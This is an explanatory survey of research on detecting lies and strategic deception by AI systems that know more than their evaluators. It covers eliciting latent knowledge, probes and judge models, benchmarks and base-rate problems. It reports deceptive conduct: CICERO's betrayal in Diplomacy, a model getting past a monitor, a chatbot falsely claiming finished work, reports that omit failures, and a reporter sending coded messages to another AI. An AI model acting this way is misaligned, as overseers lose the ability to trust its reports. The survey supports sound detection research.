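# Detecting deception by AI systems that know more than their evaluators

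## What it means to deceive an evaluator who knows less

Deception detection for AI systems means trying to find out whether a system's answers report what it believes. People usually catch a lie by comparing a statement with the facts, or with other evidence of what the speaker thinks. Comparing answers with the facts works as long as the evaluator (the person, group or weaker AI model judging the answers) has access to those facts. It works less well when there is a knowledge gap, meaning that the system knows or can work out things that the evaluator can't find out.

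Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether a piece of code is safe to release, and the system says it is. Any flaw in the code would be too subtle for the engineer to find, so the engineer has to accept or reject the answer without knowing whether it is right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which a system labels code as correct or incorrect and a human engineer grades the labels. The safety of the code is a latent fact, one that the evaluator cannot observe directly, whether or not the system can. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a capable system to report honestly what it believes, even about latent facts.

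Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the system itself thinks most probable. In symbols, let Y be the fact in question (safe or unsafe) and y the system's answer. The answer is truthful when Y = y. It is honest when, for every possible answer ŷ,

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations),

where P stands for the system's own probabilities and the observations are whatever it has seen. Truthfulness depends on the code, honesty on what the system makes of the code. The definition has an odd consequence. A system that puts the chance of safety at 55% and answers "safe" counts as honest, although most engineers would want to hear about the other 45%.

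A false answer may therefore be an honest mistake, as when the system misses the flaw and says the code is safe. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen with a 99% accuracy rate and passes on one of their rare bad calls. A second referee wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest, though the second had all the information he needed to get the call right. So an engineer who later finds the flaw can't tell from that alone whether the system lied.

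A true answer may also be dishonest. Suppose the system mistakenly believes that the code has a flaw but says it is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from a story by Sartre. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. An evaluator who checked only whether Ibbieta's statement was true would have judged it honest.

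In the plainest sense, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The traditional philosophical definition also requires that the speaker address another person and intend that person to believe the statement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, and distinguishes it from mistakes. If the system vouches for the bad code because a longer review would interfere with one of its aims, that is strategic deception. It need not involve a lie. The system could reply that the code passes every test in the suite, which is true, while knowing that no test reaches the faulty function. Philosophers call this a palter. How well any of these definitions fits present AI systems is disputed.

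Measurements show a difference between honesty and accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty by comparing what models said under pressure with what they said when asked neutrally. Across 27 models available by early 2025, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The bigger models knew more but also lied more readily, so an evaluator who took accurate answers as a sign of honesty would have misjudged them.

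### Where a knowledge gap comes from

A system can know more than its evaluator for at least four reasons, and they differ in what the evaluator could do about them.

The simplest way for an AI system to know more than its evaluator is to have seen more. Before September 1846, astronomers had only inferred that Neptune existed, because an unseen planet would explain why Uranus strayed from its expected orbit. Then Johann Gottfried Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted spot and saw the planet about one degree from its calculated position. Friedl and colleagues use the episode to show that a fact can be latent for one observer and visible to another. An AI system has the same advantage over an engineer when it has read server logs, or the source code of an outside library, that the engineer has not opened. The engineer can usually close this gap with access and some time. But if nobody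 can repeat an observation, the evaluator has only the system's record to rely on.

An AI's advantage is harder to match when it comes from better inference from the same data. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone steers by a camera and by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and a human operator receives both feeds in full. The LiDAR feed arrives as sets of points that the operator can't interpret, but the drone's software uses them to make good estimates of the size and shape of nearby objects. Sending the operator more of the same data would not help. The operator could slowly learn to read the points or could run a second program that draws them as a picture, but that program's accuracy would then limit the operator's judgement.

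A system may also have more computation than its evaluator. Friedl and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and set it aside, but it matters a good deal for code. An engineer who understands a program perfectly well may still lack the machine time to follow every path through it. More machine time would close the gap in principle, but the amount needed depends on the system's answer. If the answer is "unsafe", the system can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the engineer can run it in seconds. "Safe" is a claim about all inputs, and a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try. A formal proof of safety would make it unnecessary to try them all, if one exists and the engineer has a program that can check it.

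The remaining source is concepts that the evaluator lacks. Friedl and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. They call the failure of that assumption "ontology mismatch", and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own picture of the world. The engineer faces the reverse problem. The system may sort programs by a property that predicts failures but that the engineer has no word for, and a yes or no about "safety" would then be a rough translation at best. The engineer might learn the missing concept with effort, but cannot tell beforehand which concept it is or how long learning it would take.

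### How researchers build and test a lie detector

A lie detector for AI scores how likely a system's answer is to be a lie. *Caught in the Act* (2025) makes the usual distinction between black-box methods, which use only a model's outputs, and white-box methods, which also use its internals, such as the activity inside the network while it produces an answer.

The most common black-box method is a judge model, a second AI model that reads the conversation and outputs a verdict. The most common white-box method is a probe. To build one, researchers record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, during answers they have already labelled as lies or as honest. They then fit a small classifier to separate the two groups. A linear probe has one weight for each number, so scoring a new answer only requires multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

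Probes attract interest because a model's words alone sometimes cannot show whether it is lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from AI models. In one of its datasets, a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave the same reply, "I do not know the answer," 190 times, and 78 of those replies were lies while 112 were honest. The judge model, the strongest detector on the benchmark overall, could not detect the lies in this dataset.

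Testing any detector requires ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system under test. For lies, the researcher needs to know both what is true and what the system believed. Smith and colleagues argue that the field still lacks the examples it needs, ones that a researcher can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Researchers label examples in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption.

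Ren and colleagues asked each model about a fact three times without pressure, took a consistent answer as the model's belief, and counted a lie when the model contradicted that belief under pressure. This assumes that the answers given without pressure are honest. They used AI models to sort the replies, and on a sample of 150, the AI labels agreed with labels made by hand 86.4% of the time.

Other researchers train a model organism, which is a model with a deliberate flaw. For example, one model in Liars' Bench knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The researchers know what the training was meant to produce, but Smith and colleagues point out that establishing what such a model believes or intends is still just as hard.

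A third source of labels is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. If that text states a plan to mislead the user, the answer is easy to label as deceptive. But if the model deceives without writing down its plan, the answer gets labeled honest, and a detector tested on such labels may only be good at spotting deception that the model writes down. The method is also getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

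When answers are labelled as lies or honest, researchers mostly report either AUROC or balanced accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It measures ranking, so it needs no threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, given a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when lies are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that never raises an alarm has 99.9% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

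A detector can be good at ranking lies above honest answers yet miss most or all of the lies when false alarms are limited. On the dataset of denied knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct ranked the lies well but caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. They also compared six detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because AUROC needs no threshold, but acknowledges that real use requires strict limits on false alarms.

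### When lies are rare

Those limits have to be strict because most answers are honest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 lies and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged answers, or 1.8%, are lies.

A rate of one in 1,000 is realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. The table lists four of their rates and, for each, the share of flags that would be correct if the imaginary detector above looked only for that behaviour.

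| Behaviour | Cases per 100,000 answers | Share of flags that would be real |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its chain of thought indicates is not | 322 | 5.5% |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 259 | 4.5% |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 207 | 3.6% |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 35 | 0.6% |

AI graders that read the chain of thought supplied these counts, so deception that left no trace there is missing from them.

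When deception is rare, reducing false alarms improves a detector's precision more than raising its catch rate. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give an example from fraud by faked video and voice. If one interaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, a detector that catches 90% of fraud and passes 99.9% of legitimate interactions has a precision of 47.4%, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. Detectors for AI lies also have to trade catch rate against false alarms. The one in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) catches most lies while flagging only 0.1% of honest answers, but to catch more than 99% of lies it has to flag over 10% of honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, more than a third of its flags would be correct at the first setting and about 1% at the second.

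Doctors follow a positive result from this kind of screening test with a better test. Here, about 98 in 100 flags are false, and the engineer has no better test to check them with, so each flagged answer goes back to the person who could not judge it in the first place.

The engineer also can't find out how accurate the detector is on questions that nobody can check. Measuring the catch rate requires known lies, and measuring the false-alarm rate requires answers known to be honest. Both have to come from questions that somebody could check, and the rates may be different on the rest. For those, the engineer sees only the number of flags. A count of 5,085 in 100,000 fits the example above, but it fits equally well with no lies and a false-alarm rate of about 5.1%, or with 5,650 lies, 90% of them caught, and no false alarms.

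## Which systems and behaviours current accounts of deception cover

To collect known lies, a researcher has to decide what counts as a lie, and the definitions in use cover different systems and behaviours. Some definitions depend on what the system believes, so an evaluator could apply them without knowing the right answer. Others depend on whether a statement is true or whether people end up with false beliefs, which is harder to establish when the system knows more than its evaluator.

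### Definitions based on belief and intention

The traditional definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, requires a speaker to make a statement, believe it is false, address it to someone and intend that person to believe it is true. A system that believes some code is unsafe but tells an engineer it is safe meets all four conditions if it intends the engineer to believe the code is safe. It has lied even if the engineer doesn't believe it, because the definition doesn't require a lie to succeed.

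Since a lie must be a statement, keeping quiet is not normally lying. But silence can be a statement if people have agreed on what it means. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand when asked questions. The court took this as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury.

The addressee condition rules out some cases that an AI developer would want a detector to catch. On the traditional definition, nobody can lie to an eavesdropper, or to anything they take to be a non-person, such as a dog or a robot. They can lie to a person through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine. So an AI agent that sends another agent a false message, knowing that a human monitor reads the channel, has not lied to the monitor. A false answer to a judge model is a lie only if the system means it for the people who rely on the judge.

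According to Smith and colleagues, the definition in Liars' Bench requires only a statement that the system disbelieves, without an addressee or an intention to deceive. They focus on strategic deception, which does require that intention. Their sources for this concept include *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward and colleagues, 2023), which defines intention in causal games, formal models of how agents' decisions affect events and each other. An evaluator needs evidence of what the system believes to apply the Liars' Bench definition, and also needs evidence of its aims to identify strategic deception.

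### Definitions that try to do without belief

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception in *AI Deception* as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They chose this wording because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. The definition covers systems that never use language, such as AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar learned to distract opponents by sending troops to places it was not going to attack.

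Park and colleagues' most detailed example is CICERO, Meta's system for *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. The researchers could show the deception because they had transcripts of both conversations, while the player in charge of England had only one.

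Park and colleagues define deception very broadly. They also count sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of accuracy), explanations that do not reflect a system's real reasons, and the repetition of popular myths from training text, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A system trained to imitate text is always pursuing something other than truth, so almost any error it makes consistently could qualify as deception.

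Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, add that the deceiver must stand to gain. They call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the system's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. To distinguish deception from simply making things up, they look for false signals that become more likely as they become more useful, recur in similar situations and measurably change what the receiver does. Researchers can test for these patterns without settling whether the system intended to deceive. But the definition still requires attributing a belief to the system, because the receiver's belief has to differ from it.

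In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed judging the statement instead of the speaker. They call a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Suppose an AI salesman claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. Evaluators would establish what the hats block, then check what other AI systems built for similar purposes say about them. If almost all of those systems give a much more truthful answer, or say they don't know, the claim is negligent. The salesman's own capability doesn't affect this judgement, so a developer can't escape blame by deploying a system that seems too weak to recognise the falsehood.

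Evans and colleagues had several reasons for not relying on honesty. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Training that rewarded both honesty and a useful falsehood might teach a system to believe the falsehood. A large network of AI systems might mislead people without any part saying anything it believed was false, much as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat what colleagues know to be false.

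A standard of truthfulness does not separate lies from careless mistakes. Ren and colleagues object that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. That may be acceptable to a regulator who wants fewer damaging falsehoods. It is a bigger problem for an evaluator who knows less than the system, because applying the standard requires someone to know whether the system's statements are true.

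### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Definitions based on belief have a different problem: researchers often can't tell what a model believes or intends. Smith and colleagues begin with three levels of deception adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig whatever it does. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may show conditioned deception, because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player who bluffs uses tactical deception, acting because of what the opponent will believe.

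Smith and colleagues want to detect only strategic deception. They accept that other kinds do harm, but think developers can often deal with those by ordinary means. For example, a developer can measure how often a chatbot flatters users and train it to do so less. But a system that deceives strategically might behave well during the measurement.

The first of Smith and colleagues' three labelling problems is telling a habit from a strategy. In their dog example, the owner could look openly sceptical and see whether the dog changes its approach. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit. Their AI example is a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. The model's training data favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured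 applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out how to hide its reasons, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit, but say further experiments are needed to find out.

Roleplay creates a second difficulty. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and after an incident the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but included stage directions about snapping to attention and keeping a steady voice. MASK would score the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model meant to fool anyone, any more than a novelist does. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

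That doubt assumes there is a real character behind the role. A LessWrong commenter on Smith and colleagues' paper questioned this. A human actor will usually drop a role if the stakes become high enough, but a language model may have no self to return to, only a default persona. The commenter argued that safety depends on whether the model would stop playing a deceiver in a real emergency. Park and colleagues similarly consider a system that adopts deceptive roles worth monitoring, whether or not the role is sincere.

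The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. A researcher might label its later claims to be Qwen as lies, because without the prompt it says it is Gemini. But Gemini was very hard to persuade to give up the new identity. When the instructions instead said "pretend you are Qwen", telling it to stop roleplaying was enough to make it identify as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt had probably changed the model's belief, and that its answers under that prompt were better described as honest.

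All three problems stem from the way people normally work out what others believe. If we know what an animal wants, we can infer its beliefs from what it does. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's aims and its beliefs. A chatbot also only talks, so nobody can compare its words with its other actions. If it says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, the evaluator has to decide which statement reflected its belief.

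### Ways around the labelling problems

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds, the first of which is to detect statements the model knows to be false, regardless of its intention. They see some promise in this, since a model that can deceive strategically must be able to make such statements, and researchers can produce examples of them more easily than examples of strategic deception. An evaluator could also question a model after a test and run the detector on its replies. But the same labelling problems arise. A model trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears may know that the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

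The second workaround, labelling by the chain of thought, may become less reliable if future models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, or write it in a form that a monitor can't read. A third option is to train a belief into a model, for example with invented documents that present a false claim as true. The model doesn't always come to believe the claim, particularly if it is implausible, so researchers still have to check. Checking is harder if they also train the model to hide what it believes.

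The fourth workaround is to study deception as it occurs in real or realistic work. An agent that edits files and runs programs leaves more evidence than a chatbot because its actions may contradict its statements, but there are also more possible explanations for what it did. The last workaround is to hope that detectors built on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can show this has worked without reliable examples of strategic deception to test on, though they do not say it will fail.

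They also suggest a test that would not need labelled lies. Two equally skilled players would play a game that rewards lying, and only one would have the lie detector. If that player won clearly more than half the games, the detector must be providing useful information. However, current models struggle to lie in such games without writing out their reasoning, and anyone who could read that reasoning might not need the detector.

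In a LessWrong reply to Smith and colleagues, one of the researchers behind Liars' Bench praised the paper and agreed that progress had been slow, but was more optimistic about detecting statements that a model believes to be false. The researcher argued that it is possible to measure whether a model believes many factual claims, and that knowing a system disbelieves its own answer would be valuable even without proof of what it was trying to achieve.

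This seems right, and it matters most when the system knows more than its evaluator. The engineer would learn a lot from finding out that the system does not believe the code is safe, and could find this out without knowing whether the code is safe. But it is difficult to measure what the system believes. Smith and colleagues point out that checking for consistent answers may fail when a model is keeping up a lie, which is exactly when the engineer needs the check.

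Later work supports both sides. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. For most of the families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then built 13 model organisms and used the models' chains of thought to verify their hidden beliefs, which shows that researchers can produce better examples, at least with models that write out their beliefs.

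The reply on LessWrong was also limited to factual statements. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, which looks back on a lie-detection contest, notes that the contest's lies were mostly factual claims that could be checked without understanding anyone's goals. While using AI agents for the research, the organisers saw how a system might instead lie when weighing evidence or making a judgement call. They could not see how a judge weaker than the system would help much in detecting such lies.

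### Seven cases

The table applies five of these definitions to seven cases. The bottom row lists what an evaluator must find out to apply each definition. An evaluation simulator is a system that gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct rather than the answer it believes.

| Case | Traditional lie | Statement believed false (Liars' Bench) | Strategic deception (Smith and colleagues) | Systematic false beliefs (Park and colleagues) | Negligent falsehood (Evans and colleagues) |
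|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot states a known falsehood | Yes, if it wants the user to believe it | Yes | Only if it is trying to achieve something by it | Yes, if it does so systematically for another end | Yes, if other AI systems could have known better |
| Sycophantic answer | Only if it disbelieves the answer and wants the user to believe it | Only if it disbelieves the answer | Only if it is trying to mislead | Yes | Yes, if the answer is likely to be false and AI systems could tell |
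| Invented explanation that the model can't check | No | No | No | Yes | Only if AI systems could tell it was likely to be false |
| Evaluation simulator | Unclear | Yes, when its answer differs from its belief | Unclear | Yes, when its answers are wrong | Yes, but its own evaluators would miss it |
| Long report with a crucial omission and no false sentence | No | No | Yes, if it is trying to mislead | Yes, if it does so systematically | No |
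| Scientific model that only outputs predictions | No | No | No, unless it has aims of its own | Only if training for another end skews its predictions | No |
| System whose concepts have no human counterpart | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if it picks words in order to mislead | Unclear | Yes, if its words are likely to be false as people understand them |
| *What the evaluator must find out* | *Belief, addressee and intention* | *Belief* | *Belief and aim* | *The facts, and what the system was optimising for* | *The facts, and what AI systems could have known* |

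Definitions of deception disagree about sycophancy because a chatbot that agrees with a user may have had no firm opinion of its own. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first labelled an answer as a sycophantic lie if it changed after the user gave an opinion. Many of these changes were probably random. After GPT-5 reviewed the evidence, about a quarter of the labels across all their types of lie were different, with the differences concentrated in sycophancy. Park and colleagues' definition does not depend on the chatbot's own opinion. Applying it would only require knowing that the chatbot regularly leaves users with false beliefs, and therefore which of the users' opinions are false.

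A model can invent a false explanation for its answer without being able to know that the explanation is false. In one test by Hopkins and colleagues, the examples in the prompt taught a model that a star marks the correct answer. The model then chose a wrong answer with a star beside it, and justified the choice with an argument about the best way to record data on fish. Hopkins and colleagues called such explanations lies, but they later suggest that the part of the process that wrote the explanation may have had no information about the star. In that case, the model did not disbelieve anything it said. A negligence standard could still apply if AI systems can know that their accounts of their own reasoning are often wrong, because the model could have expressed some doubt.

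Evaluation simulators are hard to classify under nearly every definition. If one believes that the code is unsafe but says "safe" because the engineer would judge that correct, it has stated something it believes to be false. It is less clear whether it intends to deceive, since it is seeking approval and the engineer may already have thought the code was safe. Under Evans and colleagues' standard, the answer would count as negligent if better-informed evaluators looked at it. But if the evaluators who establish the facts are the same people whose judgement the system predicts, they will pass every answer for which it predicts their judgement correctly.

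A model such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, makes no statements that it could disbelieve. Evans and colleagues restrict their proposal to systems that use language and leave out narrower ones such as image classifiers. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines lie detection as classifying whether a given statement is a lie for a given model, so it doesn't apply to AlphaFold either. Only Park and colleagues' definition can clearly apply to such a model. If training rewarded the model for making one company's drug candidates look stable, its predictions could systematically mislead chemists even though it asserted nothing. In practice, a chemist may hear about the predictions from a chatbot, which can lie when it summarises them.

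When a system uses unfamiliar concepts, it is hard to match its beliefs to sentences. Smith and colleagues point out that this is hard even with people. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, if a system sorts programs by an unnamed property, there may be no fact about whether it believes that the code is "safe". Evans and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by interpreting an ambiguous statement as listeners are likely to understand it. The engineer could then hold the system to the ordinary meaning of "safe", provided someone can find out whether the code is safe in that sense.

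### Misleading reports without a false sentence

Suppose the engineer asks an AI agent to review the code and gets a forty-page report in which every sentence is true. The report describes hundreds of tests that the code passed but leaves out that the agent saw one function fail and did not investigate. The engineer reads the report and releases the code.

The agent has not lied under the traditional definition or the one in Liars' Bench. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. If the agent left out the failure so that the engineer would release the code, it engaged in strategic deception. Chen and colleagues discuss such cases as strategic silence. Evans and colleagues want a "broadly truthful" system to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they leave this out of their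 proposed standard because it is too vague to enforce.

Omission also makes examples harder to label. In another MASK scenario, a church has rodents, and a visitor asks whether the staff know about any. The model replied that the staff were dealing with a minor pest problem and invented reassuring details, such as that it was confined to areas away from the sanctuary. MASK marked the reply as honest because it checked only whether the staff knew. Smith and colleagues found that a judge model reading the whole conversation often disagreed with MASK on cases like this. The judge had an advantage here because the instructions it could read contained the relevant facts.

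Counting omissions as lies raises the question of intent again. Hopkins and colleagues told their judge models to look only at content and not to infer intent, but the same instructions listed omission as a kind of lie and defined it as "deliberately" leaving out important information. Every report leaves something out, so a judge needs information about what could have been included to decide which omissions matter.

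One remedy is to turn the omission into a statement. The engineer and the agent could agree that a report with no warning means the agent found no failures, much as the juror's silence meant "no". *The Promise of White-Box Tools* suggests a more general version. An evaluator could supply the answer "yes" to the question "Did you answer everything as you believe the user would expect" with full information, and check whether a detector scores that "yes" as a lie. The evaluator would not need to know what is missing, but would need a detector that works on words the model did not choose. FAR.AI says it is an open question whether such detectors are practical.

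Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system whether the user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day, and whether a firm of independent auditors would consider the conversation misleading. These questions could expose the missing test failure, which an auditor would find in the logs. They would be less useful for something no auditor could discover, because the system could truthfully predict that the auditors would find nothing wrong.

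### Judging systems that know more than people

Evans and colleagues recognised that their standard would have the same limit. They wrote that evaluators should generally understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they judge. Otherwise, when evaluators can't verify a system's claim, they can either penalise it, and people lose the benefit of what the system knows, or assume it is right, and the system can lie freely.

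In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought that a group of human experts with enough time and money could still outperform AI on almost all questions, and that scientists could check AlphaFold's predictions in the laboratory. They expected AI to overtake people on some topics well before it did so on all of them. AI systems now produce some claims that nobody has yet been able to assess. Consulting experts would not always expose a lie either, because, as Evans and colleagues warned, a system could tell the truth to people who know a subject and lie to those who don't.

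For questions that evaluators cannot settle, *Truthful AI* proposes treating confident statements as negligent and allowing suitably tentative ones. A system could report a surprising result if it made clear that others disagree or have not confirmed it. This rule is reasonable when nobody knows the answer, but it works less well when the system knows, because the system would have to sound less certain than it is. A dishonest system could also hedge, and Evans and colleagues concede that hedging may not protect some users from very skilful deception.

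The test for negligence also gets harder to apply. It compares a system with others that do similar work, and Evans and colleagues note that this may fail in new fields or where one type of system dominates. If only one system understands a problem, the others will answer that they don't know. Those answers cannot show whether the system that understands it made an honest discovery or a claim it should have recognised as false.

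Evans and colleagues therefore expected evaluators to stop checking individual statements and rely on two other kinds of evidence. The first is how developers trained the system, if some training method is known to produce truthful systems. They mention the hope that a system trained to be truthful on questions people can check will also be truthful on the rest, but say this is very unclear. The second is the judgement of AI systems that people already trust. A person could evaluate statements with the help of many copies of one system, and developers could then train the next system to imitate those evaluations and repeat the process.

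They also discuss examining a system's internal workings, which they compare to checking the axioms of a formal system instead of each theorem. This could include a lie detector for AI, but it would not flag a false answer that the system believed.

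## Theoretical results on training and testing for honesty

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked whether a system trained to answer truthfully where people can check its answers will also do so where they can't. They looked for a training method that would succeed however the system reasoned, and for each candidate they described a situation in which it would fail.

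### The guarded diamond

In their example, an AI system runs the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, which is too complicated for the vault's owner to operate. Before acting, the system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences stop a thief, but others let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, so the video looks just as good.

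The part of the system that predicts the video must contain some information about the picture, or it could not predict what the camera would show after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" To train it, people label scenes they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

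Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. An honest reporter translates the predictor's conclusion about the diamond into human terms. An evaluation simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers on every scene that people understand. If the diamond is gone but the video would fool everyone, the honest reporter answers that it is gone, while the evaluation simulator answers that it is safe.

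Christiano and colleagues describe the reporters more exactly by supposing that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables affect the probabilities of others. The person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The honest reporter searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into one of the location values in the person's network. The evaluation simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then runs the person's network on them.

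An evaluation simulator can arise without anyone, including the system, setting out to deceive. People produced the labels by watching videos, so predicting what people conclude from videos is a natural way to predict the labels. If the people ever make a mistake, the evaluation simulator copies it and scores higher than the honest reporter.

### Remedies and counterexamples

One remedy is to take the labels from somebody who knows more than the viewer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the viewer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated this viewer would mislabel the scene, but a reporter that simulated a viewer who checks all hundred flaws would label it correctly. The second reporter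 would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows, such as an obscure way of corrupting computer memory.

AI assistants might teach people the missing physics so that the labels reflect it. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object that training them to explain what a predictor has learned may take too much computation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. With the same amount of computation, the predictor could contain knowledge that no assistant had managed to teach, and the reporter could simulate the best-taught person.

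Other remedies keep the labels unchanged and penalise the evaluation simulator for how it works. The simulator seems to need a complete model of human reasoning, whereas the honest reporter needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. A complexity penalty would therefore favour honesty as long as the dictionary is short. But if the predictor tracks atoms and the question is how many people are in the room, the dictionary might be longer than the model of human reasoning.

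A cleverer penalty applies to reporters that wait for later parts of the prediction before answering. The predictor computes events roughly in order, so it computes the theft of the diamond before what the camera will show afterwards. The honest reporter can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, while the evaluation simulator needs the finished video. This penalty fails if a careful thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond later, if at all. After the tampering, the predictor can already determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that answered as soon as it could predict what people would believe would be faster than the honest one.

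These counterexamples describe possible worlds, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim that present systems work this way. They want a method that works even in the worst case because one that works on today's AI might fail soon after AI overtakes people, leaving little time to find another. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. If the group had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust any plan if even one reporter flagged tampering. A reporter that fails will probably give the answers people would give, so a warning that no person would have raised deserves attention even if the other reporters do not flag the problem.

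In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the report, offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, from 197 proposals. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main types of winning proposal.

Many winners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. An evaluation simulator would be little help, since it gives the same answers about a real diamond and a perfect picture of one. But a dishonest reporter could pass information to the second AI in code. For example, if people cannot check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can encode a message in its answers about it.

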